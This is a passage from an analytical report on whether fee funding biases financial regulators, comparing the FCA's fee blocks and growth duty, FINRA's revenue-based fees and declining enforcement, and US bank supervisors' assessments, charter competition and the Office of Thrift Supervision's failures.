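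The extra money from small firms reduces what larger ones must pay. Variable rates for consumer credit fell by almost 13% in 2025/26, and the FCA cited higher minimum fees and rising incomes as reasons. Existing firms also subsidise newcomers, since application fees cover only part of the cost of assessing applications. The FCA defends this as a way to encourage competition.

The FCA as a whole depends little on any one firm's fees. At the 2026/27 rates, a bank with £500 billion of deposits, about 12% of the total, would owe roughly £13.2 million in fees on those deposits. That is 13% of the budget allocated to deposit takers but only 1.7% of the FCA's total budget. The bank would also pay fees in other blocks, but its departure could hardly leave the FCA short of money.

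But in a small block, one large firm's departure could raise the others' fees sharply or force the FCA to spread the cost more widely. There are only four trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades, and two repositories for securitisations. The Society of Lloyd's, which runs the London insurance market, has a block to itself, so the FCA charges it a flat £443,963 instead of setting a rate.

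A related problem arises when a few firms cause an unusually large cost. In 2024 the FCA ordered a review of ten car-finance lenders, which paid about £12.5 million for it directly. The FCA later proposed to refund them and charge a wider group of lenders, because the review had exposed misconduct across the sector. Dividing this cost depended as much on who had caused it as on the size of each firm.

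### What firms objected to in 2026

Only seven respondents commented on the proposed fee rates for 2026/27, and four of them supported the proposals. One trade body complained that information about the FCA's spending was fragmented, and asked for a clearer breakdown of costs and of any subsidy between blocks. The FCA replied that its work programme set out its costs and that it allocated them according to firms' permissions and activities. This explains the method, but a firm would still struggle to check whether its block was subsidising another.

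A trade body also asked the FCA to postpone the last increase in minimum fees and cover the gap from its reserves. The FCA refused, because it wanted minimum fees to reflect the basic cost of regulation.

A small unit in the FCA oversees the 22 professional bodies that check whether lawyers and accountants comply with money-laundering rules. One of these bodies complained that the few largest paid a disproportionate share of the fees. The government plans to transfer the bodies' supervisory work to the FCA. The FCA did not settle whether the fees were fair, but said it was considering how to charge during and after the transfer and would consult later.

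Specific questions about allocation had more effect. In response to a question about a project on simplified financial advice, the FCA agreed that general insurance brokers should not be paying for it. Another trade body asked why three blocks faced increases above 1%. The FCA defended two of the increases. For the third, it found that it had charged firms with appointed representatives for projects that did not concern them, and it cut their increase from 4.4% to 0.6%.

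These corrections changed who paid, but the total was £788.9 million before and after the consultation. A firm that wins an argument about its block's share can save money immediately, while a cut in the whole budget would also benefit thousands of firms that did nothing to obtain it. Consultation is therefore better at correcting how the budget is divided than at controlling its size.

### Who restrains the budget

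The FCA's board made the 2026/27 fee rules on June 25. The *Periodic Fees (2026/2027) and Other Fees Instrument 2026* (2026) records ministerial consent only for levies that the FCA collects for other purposes, such as debt advice. The law generally exempts fee proposals from the cost-benefit analysis that the FCA must publish for other rules. The state's chief auditor certifies the FCA's accounts and they go to Parliament, but only after the FCA has spent the money.

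Under these weak formal limits, the FCA's costs have at times risen quickly. Frost, in *FCA operating costs of £761m spiked again last year*, reported an increase of £92 million in 2023/24, mostly for staff. The FCA ran a £44.8 million deficit that year, and its reserves fell to £23.4 million. It told firms that it planned to raise its core budget by a further 8.75% for 2024/25. Inflation and new responsibilities explain some of the growth, so it does not prove that the FCA was expanding for its own sake, but no outside body had to approve the increases.

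Industry growth can soften the effect of a budget increase on fee rates, as it can for any regulator that sets its budget first. In 2025/26 the FCA's funding requirement rose by 3.8%, but 13 of the 22 rates in its published comparison fell.

The next year's figures suggest that the FCA does not always take advantage of this. Funds under management grew by 10.8%, so the FCA could have raised the portfolio managers' budget by about that much without increasing their rate, but it raised the budget by only 0.9%. The whole funding requirement rose by only 0.7%, the smallest increase in a decade according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on regulated fees and levies for 2026/27*. That figure understates the growth in costs a little, because the FCA has put off deciding how to recover the year's costs from major projects such as its work on car finance. Its staff also kept growing, from 5,379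 to 5,510 in the year to March 2026, according to Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510*.

Political pressure probably explains more of the FCA's recent budget restraint than the fee formula does. Ministers can influence the budget without approving it line by line. The government wants to cut the administrative costs of regulation for businesses by 25% by the end of this Parliament, and in July 2025 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, what he would do about it.

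### A duty to support growth

In 2023 Parliament gave the FCA a secondary objective of facilitating the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly financial services, and its growth in the medium to long term. This objective ranks below the FCA's main objectives of protecting consumers, keeping markets honest and promoting competition. It applies to rules and general policies but, according to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, not to individual decisions about authorising, supervising or punishing a firm.

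This gives the FCA a reputational stake in growth, even though its income doesn't rise with the industry. The FCA has to report on its progress, and politicians can criticise its leaders for doing too little. In November 2024, the Chancellor added to the pressure with a letter recommending a regulatory environment that facilitates growth.

There is good evidence that the objective has shaped the FCA's agenda. In its update to a House of Lords committee, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026), the FCA listed changes made in pursuit of growth, including new rules for company listings, easier access to corporate bonds for ordinary investors, and PISCES. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PRA report on progress in advancing secondary competitiveness* (2026) adds lighter reporting requirements and more streamlined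 supervision. The change to supervision shows that a duty over general policy can influence how closely the FCA looks at banks in general, even though it does not determine how the FCA treats a particular bank.

There is much less evidence that these changes have produced growth. The Lords committee complained that the published performance measures were not good enough and that the government had not shown how a larger financial sector would lead to growth in the wider economy. In its *Statement on the Financial Conduct Authority’s commitment to growth*, the FCA agreed that it needed to understand this connection better and said it had commissioned research. A 2025 GlobalCapital editorial, *FCA and PRA’s growth objective is not fit for purpose*, went further and called for the government to clarify the objective or scrap it.

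It is just as hard to prove that the growth objective has weakened protection. Some of the reforms might have happened anyway, and the FCA was running services for innovative firms long before 2023. Opening corporate bonds to ordinary savers could give them better returns or expose them to risks they do not understand, and a few calm years will not show which. The FCA's list of reforms shows that growth now influences its choices, but does not establish corrosive capture.

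The duty also affects the size of the FCA's budget. Fees are a cost to the industry, so an FCA that takes its growth objective seriously has a reason to keep its budget small, which a rate-first levy would not give it. Rathi, quoted in Insurance Age's *FCA proposes 1.4% fee rise for broker block*, spoke of "supporting growth and competitiveness while keeping our fee increases low".

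## FINRA: fees that rise with brokers' revenue and trading

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises about 3,200 American brokerage firms and the roughly 640,000 people registered to work for them. It charges its firms mainly at fixed rates on their revenue, trading and staff. Because these rates are fixed, FINRA collects more money when brokers grow, whereas the FCA's rates tend to fall when British financial firms grow. FINRA's operating revenue rose by 40% between 2021 and 2025, and in 2025 it brought 22% fewer disciplinary cases than the year before. The timing of the two trends gives little support to the idea that FINRA's stake in the industry's growth has made it more lenient.

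### A private regulator with brokers on its board

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, meaning that the industry's members run and fund it and that it enforces rules on them under government oversight. It began in July 2007 as a merger of the National Association of Securities Dealers with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA's First Five Years* (2012). Firms that deal in securities with the public must join. FINRA writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

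Ten members of FINRA's board come from brokerage firms of different sizes, according to a letter FINRA (2024) sent to its member firms. The others, apart from the chief executive, are "public governors" from outside the brokerage industry. Brokers can also hold senior posts on the board. FINRA's annual report for 2024 lists an executive of Raymond James, a large broker, as board chair, and a governor from a large firm chaired the finance committee when the board raised fees that year. Only public governors sit on the committee that reviews executives' pay.

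The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, must approve most of FINRA's rules. It also examines FINRA regularly and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions. Every three years the Government Accountability Office reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA. Unlike most of its rules, FINRA's fee changes take effect as soon as it files them with the SEC.

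Supporters of self-regulation argue that it costs taxpayers nothing and draws on the industry's expertise. It also gives the firms that pay for it seats on the board that sets the budget, whereas the owners of nuclear plants have to lobby Congress. FINRA changed its 2024 fee plan several times in response to industry representatives, and postponed more than 90% of the increase until 2026 or later. During the same discussions, members said that fees were a much smaller burden than its rules. A firm with influence over FINRA would therefore gain more from lighter rules than from lower fees.

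### Three fees with fixed rates

Most of FINRA's money comes from three fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2024) sets out the rates that applied in 2024 and 2025:

- The gross income assessment is $1,200 on a firm's first $1 million of annual revenue, plus between 0.05% and 0.37% of the rest, depending on the band. A firm with $30 billion of revenue owes $20.1 million.
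- The trading activity fee is $0.000166 for each share sold, up to $8.30 a trade, with separate rates for options and bonds. Selling 1,000 shares costs 16.6 cents, which many brokers pass on to the customer.
- The personnel assessment is $190 to $210 a year for each registered person.

FINRA's system is rate-first, although FINRA sets the rates by forecasting its costs several years ahead. The gross income assessment responds faster to growth than to decline, because firms with more than $25 million of revenue pay on either the previous year's revenue or their three-year average, whichever produces the larger bill.

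FINRA has little to gain from favouring a single firm. Its top band charges 0.12% on revenue above $25 billion, so a lenient decision that let a firm in that band earn another $1 billion would bring FINRA about $1.2 million, less than a thousandth of its income. Rules that affect the whole market matter more to FINRA's income. If a new rule reduced trading by a tenth, FINRA would lose about $51 million a year at 2025 volumes, or 3% of its revenue. For example, FINRA charges a fee on options sales, so it would lose money if a rule discouraged trading in options that expire on the day people buy them. These made up about 30% of options transactions in 2025, according to FINRA's (2026) news release on its industry statistics.

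### Market growth in 2025, higher rates in 2026

The figures below come from FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) and its April budget summary (FINRA, 2026). FINRA's revenue is net of rebates of $50 million in 2025 and $100 million in 2026.

| Year | Members' revenue | FINRA's operating revenue | FINRA's operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $398.5bn | $1,153m | $989m |
| 2022 | $421.3bn | $1,105m | $1,085m |
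| 2023 | $605.4bn | $1,142m | $1,208m |
| 2024 | $722.3bn | $1,407m | $1,320m |
| 2025 | $776.8bn | $1,616m | $1,341m |
| 2026 (budget) | – | $1,623m | $1,224m |

FINRA's income depends on its decisions to raise fees as well as on brokers' revenue and trading. In 2020, it planned a round of increases to close a persistent deficit. InvestmentNews' *Finra proposes fee increase beginning in 2022* (2020) put that round at $225 million, phased in from 2022 to 2024. A second round, announced in 2024, should add about $450 million a year by 2029.

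The first fee increases began in 2022, but revenue still fell by 4% because the trading fee brought in less and firms submitted half as many public offerings for FINRA's review, which also generates fees. The $264 million jump in 2024 came from growth in members' revenue and higher fee rates. Most 2024 bills were based on members' 2023 revenue, which had grown by 44%, while income from the gross income assessment grew by 65%. Market growth probably explains most of that 65% rise, and higher rates much of the rest.

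It is easier to separate the two in 2025, because the rates of the three main fees did not change.

| Fee | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (budget) | Rate change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $432.5m | $524.6m | $576.5m | about +5.5% |
| Trading activity | $384.3m | $508.5m | $438.6m | about +17% |
| Personnel | $122.1m | $123.0m | $147.1m | about +18% |

Together these fees brought in $217 million more in 2025 than in 2024, entirely because what they are charged on had grown. The number of shares traded, for example, rose by 44%. FINRA's total revenue, before the rebate, rose by about $260 million. The other $42 million or so came from sources including a busier market for public offerings and a higher charge for reviewing brokers' advertisements. The higher charge was part of the 2024 plan, which therefore accounted for at most a sixth of the year's revenue growth.

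For 2026, by contrast, the three fees at the old rates would have brought in roughly $120 million less than FINRA budgeted, and total revenue before rebates would have been lower than in 2025. FINRA budgeted for much less trading than in 2025, which was a record year. That forecast may be too cautious, since FINRA says it estimates its revenue conservatively.

### Returning part of the surplus

FINRA underestimated the boom when it budgeted for $1,461 million of operating revenue in 2025 (FINRA, 2025). It collected about $1,666 million before rebates. Its board returned $50 million of 2024 fees to members that year. In March 2026 it returned another $100 million, from 2025 fees, which was about half of the $205 million it had collected above budget. Each eligible firm first got back its $1,200 minimum fee, and firms shared the rest in proportion to their other regulatory fees, according to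 Investment Executive's *Brokers to get US$100-million rebate* (2026).

A rebate works like a retroactive rate cut. If FINRA always returned everything it did not need, it would in effect be budget-first, and growth would bring it no lasting gain. But FINRA has no obligation to return a set share. Its board decides what to do with a surplus after seeing the year's results, whereas in Latvia the law determines what happens to the utilities regulator's surplus. FINRA raised its main rates in January 2026, two months before it paid out $100 million because it had collected too much. Much of the money it keeps goes into its reserves.

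FINRA also responds to the charge that it profits from growth by saying that its revenue has grown roughly half as fast as its members' over the past 15 years. From 2021 to 2025, members' revenue rose by 95% and FINRA's by 40%, which is consistent with this claim. Since 2023, however, FINRA's revenue has grown faster than its members', by 41% compared with 28%, partly because of higher fee rates and partly because the gross income assessment follows revenue with a delay.

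Even over the longer period, FINRA gains from growth, though less than its members do. Its slower growth is partly due to its use of several levy bases. The number of registered representatives has hardly changed in a decade, so the personnel assessment holds back FINRA's total when revenue and trading surge. This restraint has weakened as the gross income and trading fees have grown from 48% of operating revenue in 2021 to 62% in 2025, before the rebate.

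### More income, fewer staff

FINRA shrank in 2025, although it was a good year to expand. Its staff fell from about 4,200 to about 3,700, mostly through voluntary buyouts, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report*. Budgeted operating expenses fell from $1,372 million for 2025 to $1,224 million for 2026, which FINRA rounds to a 10% cut. Niskanen's theory of budget-maximizing officials would not predict these cuts, but they fit a board on which firms that pay FINRA's fees have seats.

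The chief executive, Robert Cook, did not get a larger bonus for the record year either. His incentive payment was $2.51 million in both 2025 and 2026, on top of a salary of $1.1 million. Pay is linked to growth less directly, because FINRA, unlike an ordinary government agency, compares its salaries mainly with those at financial firms. If a boom raises pay on Wall Street, it also raises the benchmark FINRA's board uses to judge what its executives should earn.

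### A decade of fewer cases

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 552. It compiles its counts from FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives higher numbers because it includes minor violations and cases that FINRA handles for stock exchanges. The table also draws on ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Levied $60M in Fines in 2013* (2014) and InsuranceNewsNet's *Analysis of FINRA disciplinary actions shows decrease in sanctions and cases* (2023).

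| Year | Cases, Eversheds' count | Cases, FINRA's count | Firms expelled | People barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 1,535 | 24 | 429 |
| 2020 | 560 | 808 | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | 534 | 782 | 1 | 269 |
| 2022 | 463 | 743 | 7 | 227 |
| 2023 | – | 610 | 5 | 178 |
| 2024 | 552 | 730 | 4 | 182 |
| 2025 | 431 | – | 1 | 187 |

In its first five years, FINRA brought 6,291 cases, or about 1,260 a year, and expelled 99 firms. *2015 FINRA Enforcement Actions* (Eisenberg, 2016) gives 1,300 to 1,600 cases a year for the period that followed. The steepest fall was from 1,007 cases in 2017 to 638 in 2018 and 591 in 2019 (ThinkAdvisor, 2020). FINRA expelled 24 firms in 2013 and only one in 2025, but it also expelled only one in 2021.

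Fines have not followed the same pattern. They averaged about $51 million a year in the first five years, reached $134 million in 2014, dropped to $39.5 million in 2019 and came to $77.6 million in 2025. One or two large cases can change the total. Without the $26 million fine that Robinhood, an online broker, paid in 2025, Eversheds' total would have fallen by 15% instead of rising by 27%. FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget, so they do little to offset or reinforce the effect of its fees.

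FINRA's revenue and its number of cases show no consistent relationship from year to year. If income from the industry's growth made the regulator more lenient, cases might be expected to fall when revenue rose. That happened in 2023 and 2025, but in 2022 both fell, and in 2024 revenue rose by 23% and cases, by FINRA's own count, rose by 20%.

FINRA was already charging fees on revenue and trading in 2013, when it expelled 24 firms. Because the funding rule stayed much the same, it cannot by itself explain why the number of cases fell by more than half. FINRA's stake in the industry's growth might still have made it more lenient throughout those years than it would otherwise have been, but testing that would require a comparison with a similar regulator that supervises similar firms and has a different source of income.

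### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's worst known failures came in its first two years, when it was bringing far more cases than it does now. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in December 2008, and two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of selling billions of dollars in fraudulent certificates of deposit. Both men owned brokerage firms that FINRA and its predecessor had examined for years. A special committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners had missed opportunities to uncover both schemes, including credible warnings about Stanford.

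The details of the Madoff and Stanford frauds do not suggest that FINRA missed them because of its fee income. Madoff ran his fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction, and examiners were unsure whether they had authority over Stanford's certificates. The SEC, whose budget Congress sets, also missed both frauds. Any undue trust in Madoff more plausibly came from his standing in the industry. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock market while FINRA's predecessor owned it, and self-regulation depends on such closeness between the regulator and prominent members of the industry.

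### Why cases might have fallen anyway

In InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), Brian Rubin of Eversheds gives several reasons for the drop in cases, including that there are fewer firms and registered representatives. The number of firms did fall by 19% between 2015 and 2025, from 3,943 to 3,184, but cases fell by about two-thirds. The number of representatives was almost the same in both years, at just over 639,000, and it rose in 2025.

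Some of the missing firms may have switched from brokerage to investment advice, which the SEC and the states oversee. The number of firms registered only as advisers grew by 11% between 2016 and 2025. FINRA therefore has some reason to worry that strict rules will drive members away, though its statistics do not show how many firms left because of them.

Rubin also points to the strong stock market. Customers who are making money have less reason to complain, and bad advice can go unnoticed until prices fall. If this is right, a boom would raise FINRA's fee income and reduce its caseload even if FINRA were perfectly impartial. But the number of complaints FINRA received gives this little support. Investors sent it 11,908 in 2024, slightly more than in 2022 or 2023 and over twice as many as in 2020.

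Better compliance could have the same effect as a rising market. FINRA says that its case numbers leave out many investigations that end informally, and it has expanded a programme that lets firms fix problems before a formal review. It also referred 1,729 cases of suspected misconduct to other authorities in 2025, up from 1,369 the year before, so its investigators were still finding possible violations. But counts of formal cases don't show whether an informal fix corrected an honest mistake or let a firm escape a penalty it deserved.

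Politics is a plausible cause of the latest fall. InvestmentNews linked it to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, and reported that SEC enforcement against public companies fell by 71% in the 2026 fiscal year. The SEC cannot spend levy income without Congress's approval, so its much steeper fall must have a cause other than levy funding. FINRA's buyouts and the merger of its enforcement department with other units may also have disrupted casework in 2025.

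Neither reason explains much about the previous decade. FINRA's cases also declined in 2021 and 2022, under President Biden. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Enforcement Data for Calendar 2024*, which covers FINRA and other American financial regulators, found that total enforcement stayed fairly stable from 2012 to 2019. FINRA's own cases fell sharply in the last years of that period, so something specific to FINRA probably contributed. In 2017 it began a review of its whole organisation that led it to consolidate its enforcement programme. A deliberate change of policy is therefore at least as likely an explanation as a response to fee income.

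### Large firms and repeat offenders

Member governance could bias FINRA towards particular firms without making it lenient overall. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm CSG Law, which found that FINRA filed 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than in 2024. Actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. CSG Law also calculated that since 2020, actions against small firms had risen by over 90% and those against large firms had fallen by about 32%. FINRA rejected the 90% figure and said the increase was much smaller.

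Large firms are only 5% of FINRA's members but employ 83% of registered representatives, and they pay much more per firm. CSG Law's figures could result from FINRA wanting to please the firms that pay it most. They could also result from FINRA finding more violations at small firms, which have fewer compliance staff, or having more data on large ones, as Carpenter's criticism of capture studies suggests. Lisa Colone of CSG Law, once chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, accepts that there could be legitimate reasons for the figures. Small firms have a different complaint, that FINRA pursues them to keep its case numbers up because they cannot afford to fight back.

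FINRA's penalties may not remove the worst brokers from the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, most of them brokers registered with FINRA. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but other firms in the industry hired many of them.

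FINRA says it gives priority to cases involving repeated violations. It could bar more of the brokers who commit them. The lost fees would hardly deter it, because each broker brings in about $200 a year through the personnel assessment, plus a small share of the fees on the firm's revenue and trading. The brokers' employers have more to lose, because a productive broker can earn a firm far more than he or she brings FINRA. Firms like these also elect some of FINRA's governors.

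## US bank supervisors: fees when a bank can choose its regulator

A broker that deals with the public has to join FINRA, but an American bank can choose its supervisor. It can change its legal form and answer to a different agency while keeping its branches and customers. Only some of these agencies charge for supervision. One that does can lose income if it displeases a bank and the bank switches, even if the banking industry stays the same size.

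### Charters and supervisors

A charter is the licence that lets a company operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, issues national charters and supervises the banks that hold them. A state's banking department issues state charters and shares supervision with the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, or otherwise with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures deposits. Savings banks that specialise in home loans, known as thrifts, had their own federal supervisor until 2011.

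| Type of bank | Supervisor | Who charges for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC |
| State bank in the Federal Reserve System | State department and Federal Reserve | State department |
| Other state bank | State department and FDIC | State department |
| Federal thrift, until July 2011 | Office of Thrift Supervision | Office of Thrift Supervision |
| Federal thrift, since July 2011 | OCC | OCC |

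Charters once differed widely in what they allowed a bank to do. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that many of those differences have disappeared, and that many commentators now think banks choose mainly on the cost of regulation and how accessible the regulator seems. Small banks tend to prefer state charters, which are cheaper and have simpler applications, while banks with branches in several states tend to prefer a national charter.

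Banks can convert from one charter to another, and the largest have done so. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004. Most of the cost of converting is fixed, so it matters less to a large bank than to a small one. Supporters of the system say that competition between supervisors reduces unnecessary rules. Critics fear a "competition for laxity", as Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called it in 1974.

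### What the OCC charges

The OCC charges each bank twice a year on its total assets, at a rate that falls on each additional dollar as the bank gets larger. Under the 2026 schedule in the OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), a bank with $100 billion of assets owes $1,208,933 for the first $40 billion and about $27.73 for every further $1 million, a total of $2.87 million every six months. The table gives annual bills before discounts and surcharges. The 2027 figures reflect a 25% cut in rates.

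| Bank's assets | Annual fee, 2026 | Annual fee, 2027 | 2026 fee per $1m of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $17,700 | $13,300 | $177 |
| $1bn | $92,000 | $69,000 | $92 |
| $10bn | $692,000 | $519,000 | $69 |
| $100bn | $5.7m | $4.3m | $57 |
| $1,000bn | $55.2m | $41.4m | $55 |

Large banks pay the OCC less per dollar of assets, but the largest have so many assets that they still pay the most. In mid-2022, JPMorgan Chase had $3.38 trillion in assets, Bank of America had $2.44 trillion and Citibank had $1.72 trillion (Zaring, 2023). With those assets, they would pay about $186 million, $134 million and $95 million a year at the 2026 rates, and JPMorgan Chase's bill would equal the combined bills of 2,000 banks with $1 billion in assets each.

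This is a rate-first levy, and the OCC sets the rates. When banks' assets grow faster than the OCC's costs, the OCC builds up a surplus and decides what to do with it. According to the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, the 25% cut should slow the growth of a surplus that had "notably surpassed and outpaced annual budgetary requirements." The previous cut, in September 2025, was the fifth since 2017, according to regreport.info's *OCC cuts assessment rates for national banks, federal savings associations* (2025).

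Recent changes have lowered the OCC's rates overall, but by less for the largest banks, so the OCC has become relatively more dependent on them. The OCC's *Bulletin 2024-32* (2024) raised rates on assets above $40 billion by 16% and other rates by 2.65% in January 2025. *Bulletin 2025-21* (2025) then cut the rates on assets above $40 billion by 22% and the others by 30%. With the cut for 2027, the rate on assets above $40 billion will be about 32% lower than in 2024, and the rate on assets below that level about 46% lower.

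An agency that wanted the largest possible budget would be unlikely to have made these cuts. But lower fees also make a national charter more attractive, and Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026) reports that the OCC wants to encourage new entrants to the federal system. Its head, Comptroller Jonathan Gould, has made a wider case for growth. In Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital* (2026), he credits changes to capital rules, examination cycles and supervisory standards with freeing an estimated $64 billion for community banks to use. He also mentioned the largest civil penalty in the OCC's history, so the agency has not become lenient on everything. Since the OCC is giving up fee income at the same time, policy explains its support for growth better than money does.

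### What a bad rating does to the OCC's income

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS after its six components, which include capital, asset quality and management. A bank rated 3 pays the OCC a 50% surcharge, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays 100%, because weak banks take more work to supervise. A downgrade therefore brings the OCC more money if the bank stays under its supervision.

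At 2026 rates, downgrading a bank with $100 billion of assets from a 2 rating to a 3 would add $2.87 million to the $5.74 million it pays the OCC each year. If the bank left, the OCC would lose the whole $5.74 million. Leaving aside the cost of the extra supervision, the OCC could expect a net gain that year unless the downgrade created more than a one-in-three chance that the bank would leave.

For the largest banks, the surcharge adds proportionally little, because it applies only to fees on the first $250 billion of assets. A rating of 3 would add about $7 million to JPMorgan Chase's bill of $186 million, and a 4% chance of losing the bank would be enough to cancel that gain. Over the long run, an even smaller chance would be enough, because a bank that leaves may stay away for decades, while the surcharge ends when the bank's rating improves. The OCC also loses income quickly, since a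 bank that leaves by the end of June owes nothing for the second half of the year.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the standard example of a supervisor that depended too much on its largest payers. Its most important thrift, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion of assets and was the sixth-largest US bank when it failed in September 2008. The failure is still the largest of any bank in American history.

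Deposit figures give a rough idea of how much the OTS depended on Washington Mutual. According to *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2022), Washington Mutual and a smaller OTS thrift, IndyMac, together held about 3% of all US branch deposits before they failed. The thrifts still under the OTS when it closed in 2011 held 8.5%. These figures suggest that the two failed thrifts had held roughly a quarter of the deposits the OTS supervised, most of them at Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual's share of the fees would have been lower than its share of deposits if the OTS, like the OCC, charged large institutions a lower rate. Even so, few industry-wide regulators have depended so heavily on one company.

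Countrywide Financial, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the OTS from other supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say it became a thrift in 2007 because the OCC had increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disapproved of option ARMs. These were adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. Granja and Leuz date the change of charter to 2006. After being strict, the OCC lost Countrywide's fees to the OTS, a shift that did not require Countrywide to grow.

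In 2011, a US Senate subcommittee reported on Washington Mutual's collapse. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it found that the failure was largely due to delayed corrective action, which resulted from inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. The subcommittee described a "turf war" between the two agencies. They had different financial interests, since the OTS collected the thrift's fees, while the FDIC insured its deposits and would have borne the losses. If JPMorgan Chase had not taken over Washington Mutual's assets, the failure would have exhausted the deposit insurance fund.

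The OTS was also lenient towards thrifts much smaller than Washington Mutual. A government inspector general found that it had authorised, and even directed, IndyMac and another thrift, BankUnited, to backdate capital injections so that the thrifts would still count as well capitalised. Dependence on one large payer cannot fully explain this leniency. The OTS may have feared losing many thrifts to other regulators, or it may have been a poor supervisor with a tolerant culture.

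Leniency did not protect the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual, and Countrywide merged with Bank of America to avoid failure. Both buyers were national banks supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). President Obama asked Congress to fold the OTS into the OCC, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS. On July 21, 2011, the OCC took over supervision of 649 federal thrifts, and the FDIC took over 59 state-chartered thrifts.

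### Two examiners at the same bank

It is hard to compare supervisors by the banks they supervise, because banks choose their supervisors. A weak bank might pick a lenient supervisor, or a lenient supervisor might let a bank become weak. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that two supervisors gave the same bank. Since the mid-1990s, a state department and a federal agency have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the bank cannot pick its next examiner.

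The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and state examiners 38%. The gap was widest where the Federal Reserve was the federal supervisor, at 73% to 27%. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the typical variation in that bank's rating. The largest difference was in the score for management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

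Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits under federal examiners, though their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If banks were fixing problems before the tougher examiner could see them, the true gap in strictness is larger than the measured one.

States with relatively lenient departments had higher rates of bank failure, and banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later. This suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too strict. A one standard deviation larger gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of such trouble. The study does not claim that state leniency caused the failures, since lenient departments were not assigned to states at random.

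A second test covered the start of the rotation. Until then, these banks had faced both supervisors at once. Once the tougher supervisor came only half the time, their ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar national banks and thrifts. This makes it harder to argue that state and federal examiners were just dividing the work efficiently.

The sample is of limited use for questions about large payers because it contains no bank the size of Washington Mutual. It includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination and, among state members of the Federal Reserve System, only those with less than $10 billion of assets. In 1996 the average bank in the sample had about $95 million of assets if it was outside the System and $160 million if it was a member.

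### Did fees make the states lenient?

State departments charge banks for supervision, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. Fees are therefore an obvious possible explanation for state regulators' leniency. Sumit Agarwal's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of an early draft of the research, says the researchers partly blamed regulatory capture, since state departments rely on local banks' fees. The explanation had changed by the 2013 version, which found no support for what it called the corruption hypothesis, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. Departments whose examiners more often moved to the financial sector were tougher.

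The gap in leniency between state and federal examiners depended most on the local economy. It grew by about 50% when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and by about 20% when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. State officials seem to have been reluctant to crack down on banks when jobs and credit were already scarce. Inexperienced and poorly trained examiners were also more lenient. A department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made no consistent difference.

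The study lacked data on the fees each bank paid, so it used size as a stand-in, because state fees rise with a bank's assets. States were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal examiners, towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average. This is consistent with fees making states more lenient but does not establish it, because a large bank also employs more people, is harder to understand and can convert its charter more easily. In some states, the fees may also go into a general fund instead of the banking department's budget.

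The study's comparison of all banks, including those that chose their own supervisor, offers another hint. After adjustment for fixed differences between banks and for the date, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were still clearly tougher than the states, but the two federal supervisors that charged fees, the OCC and the OTS, were not clearly tougher. The study sensibly draws no conclusions from this, because it has no rotation to verify the figures for these two agencies.

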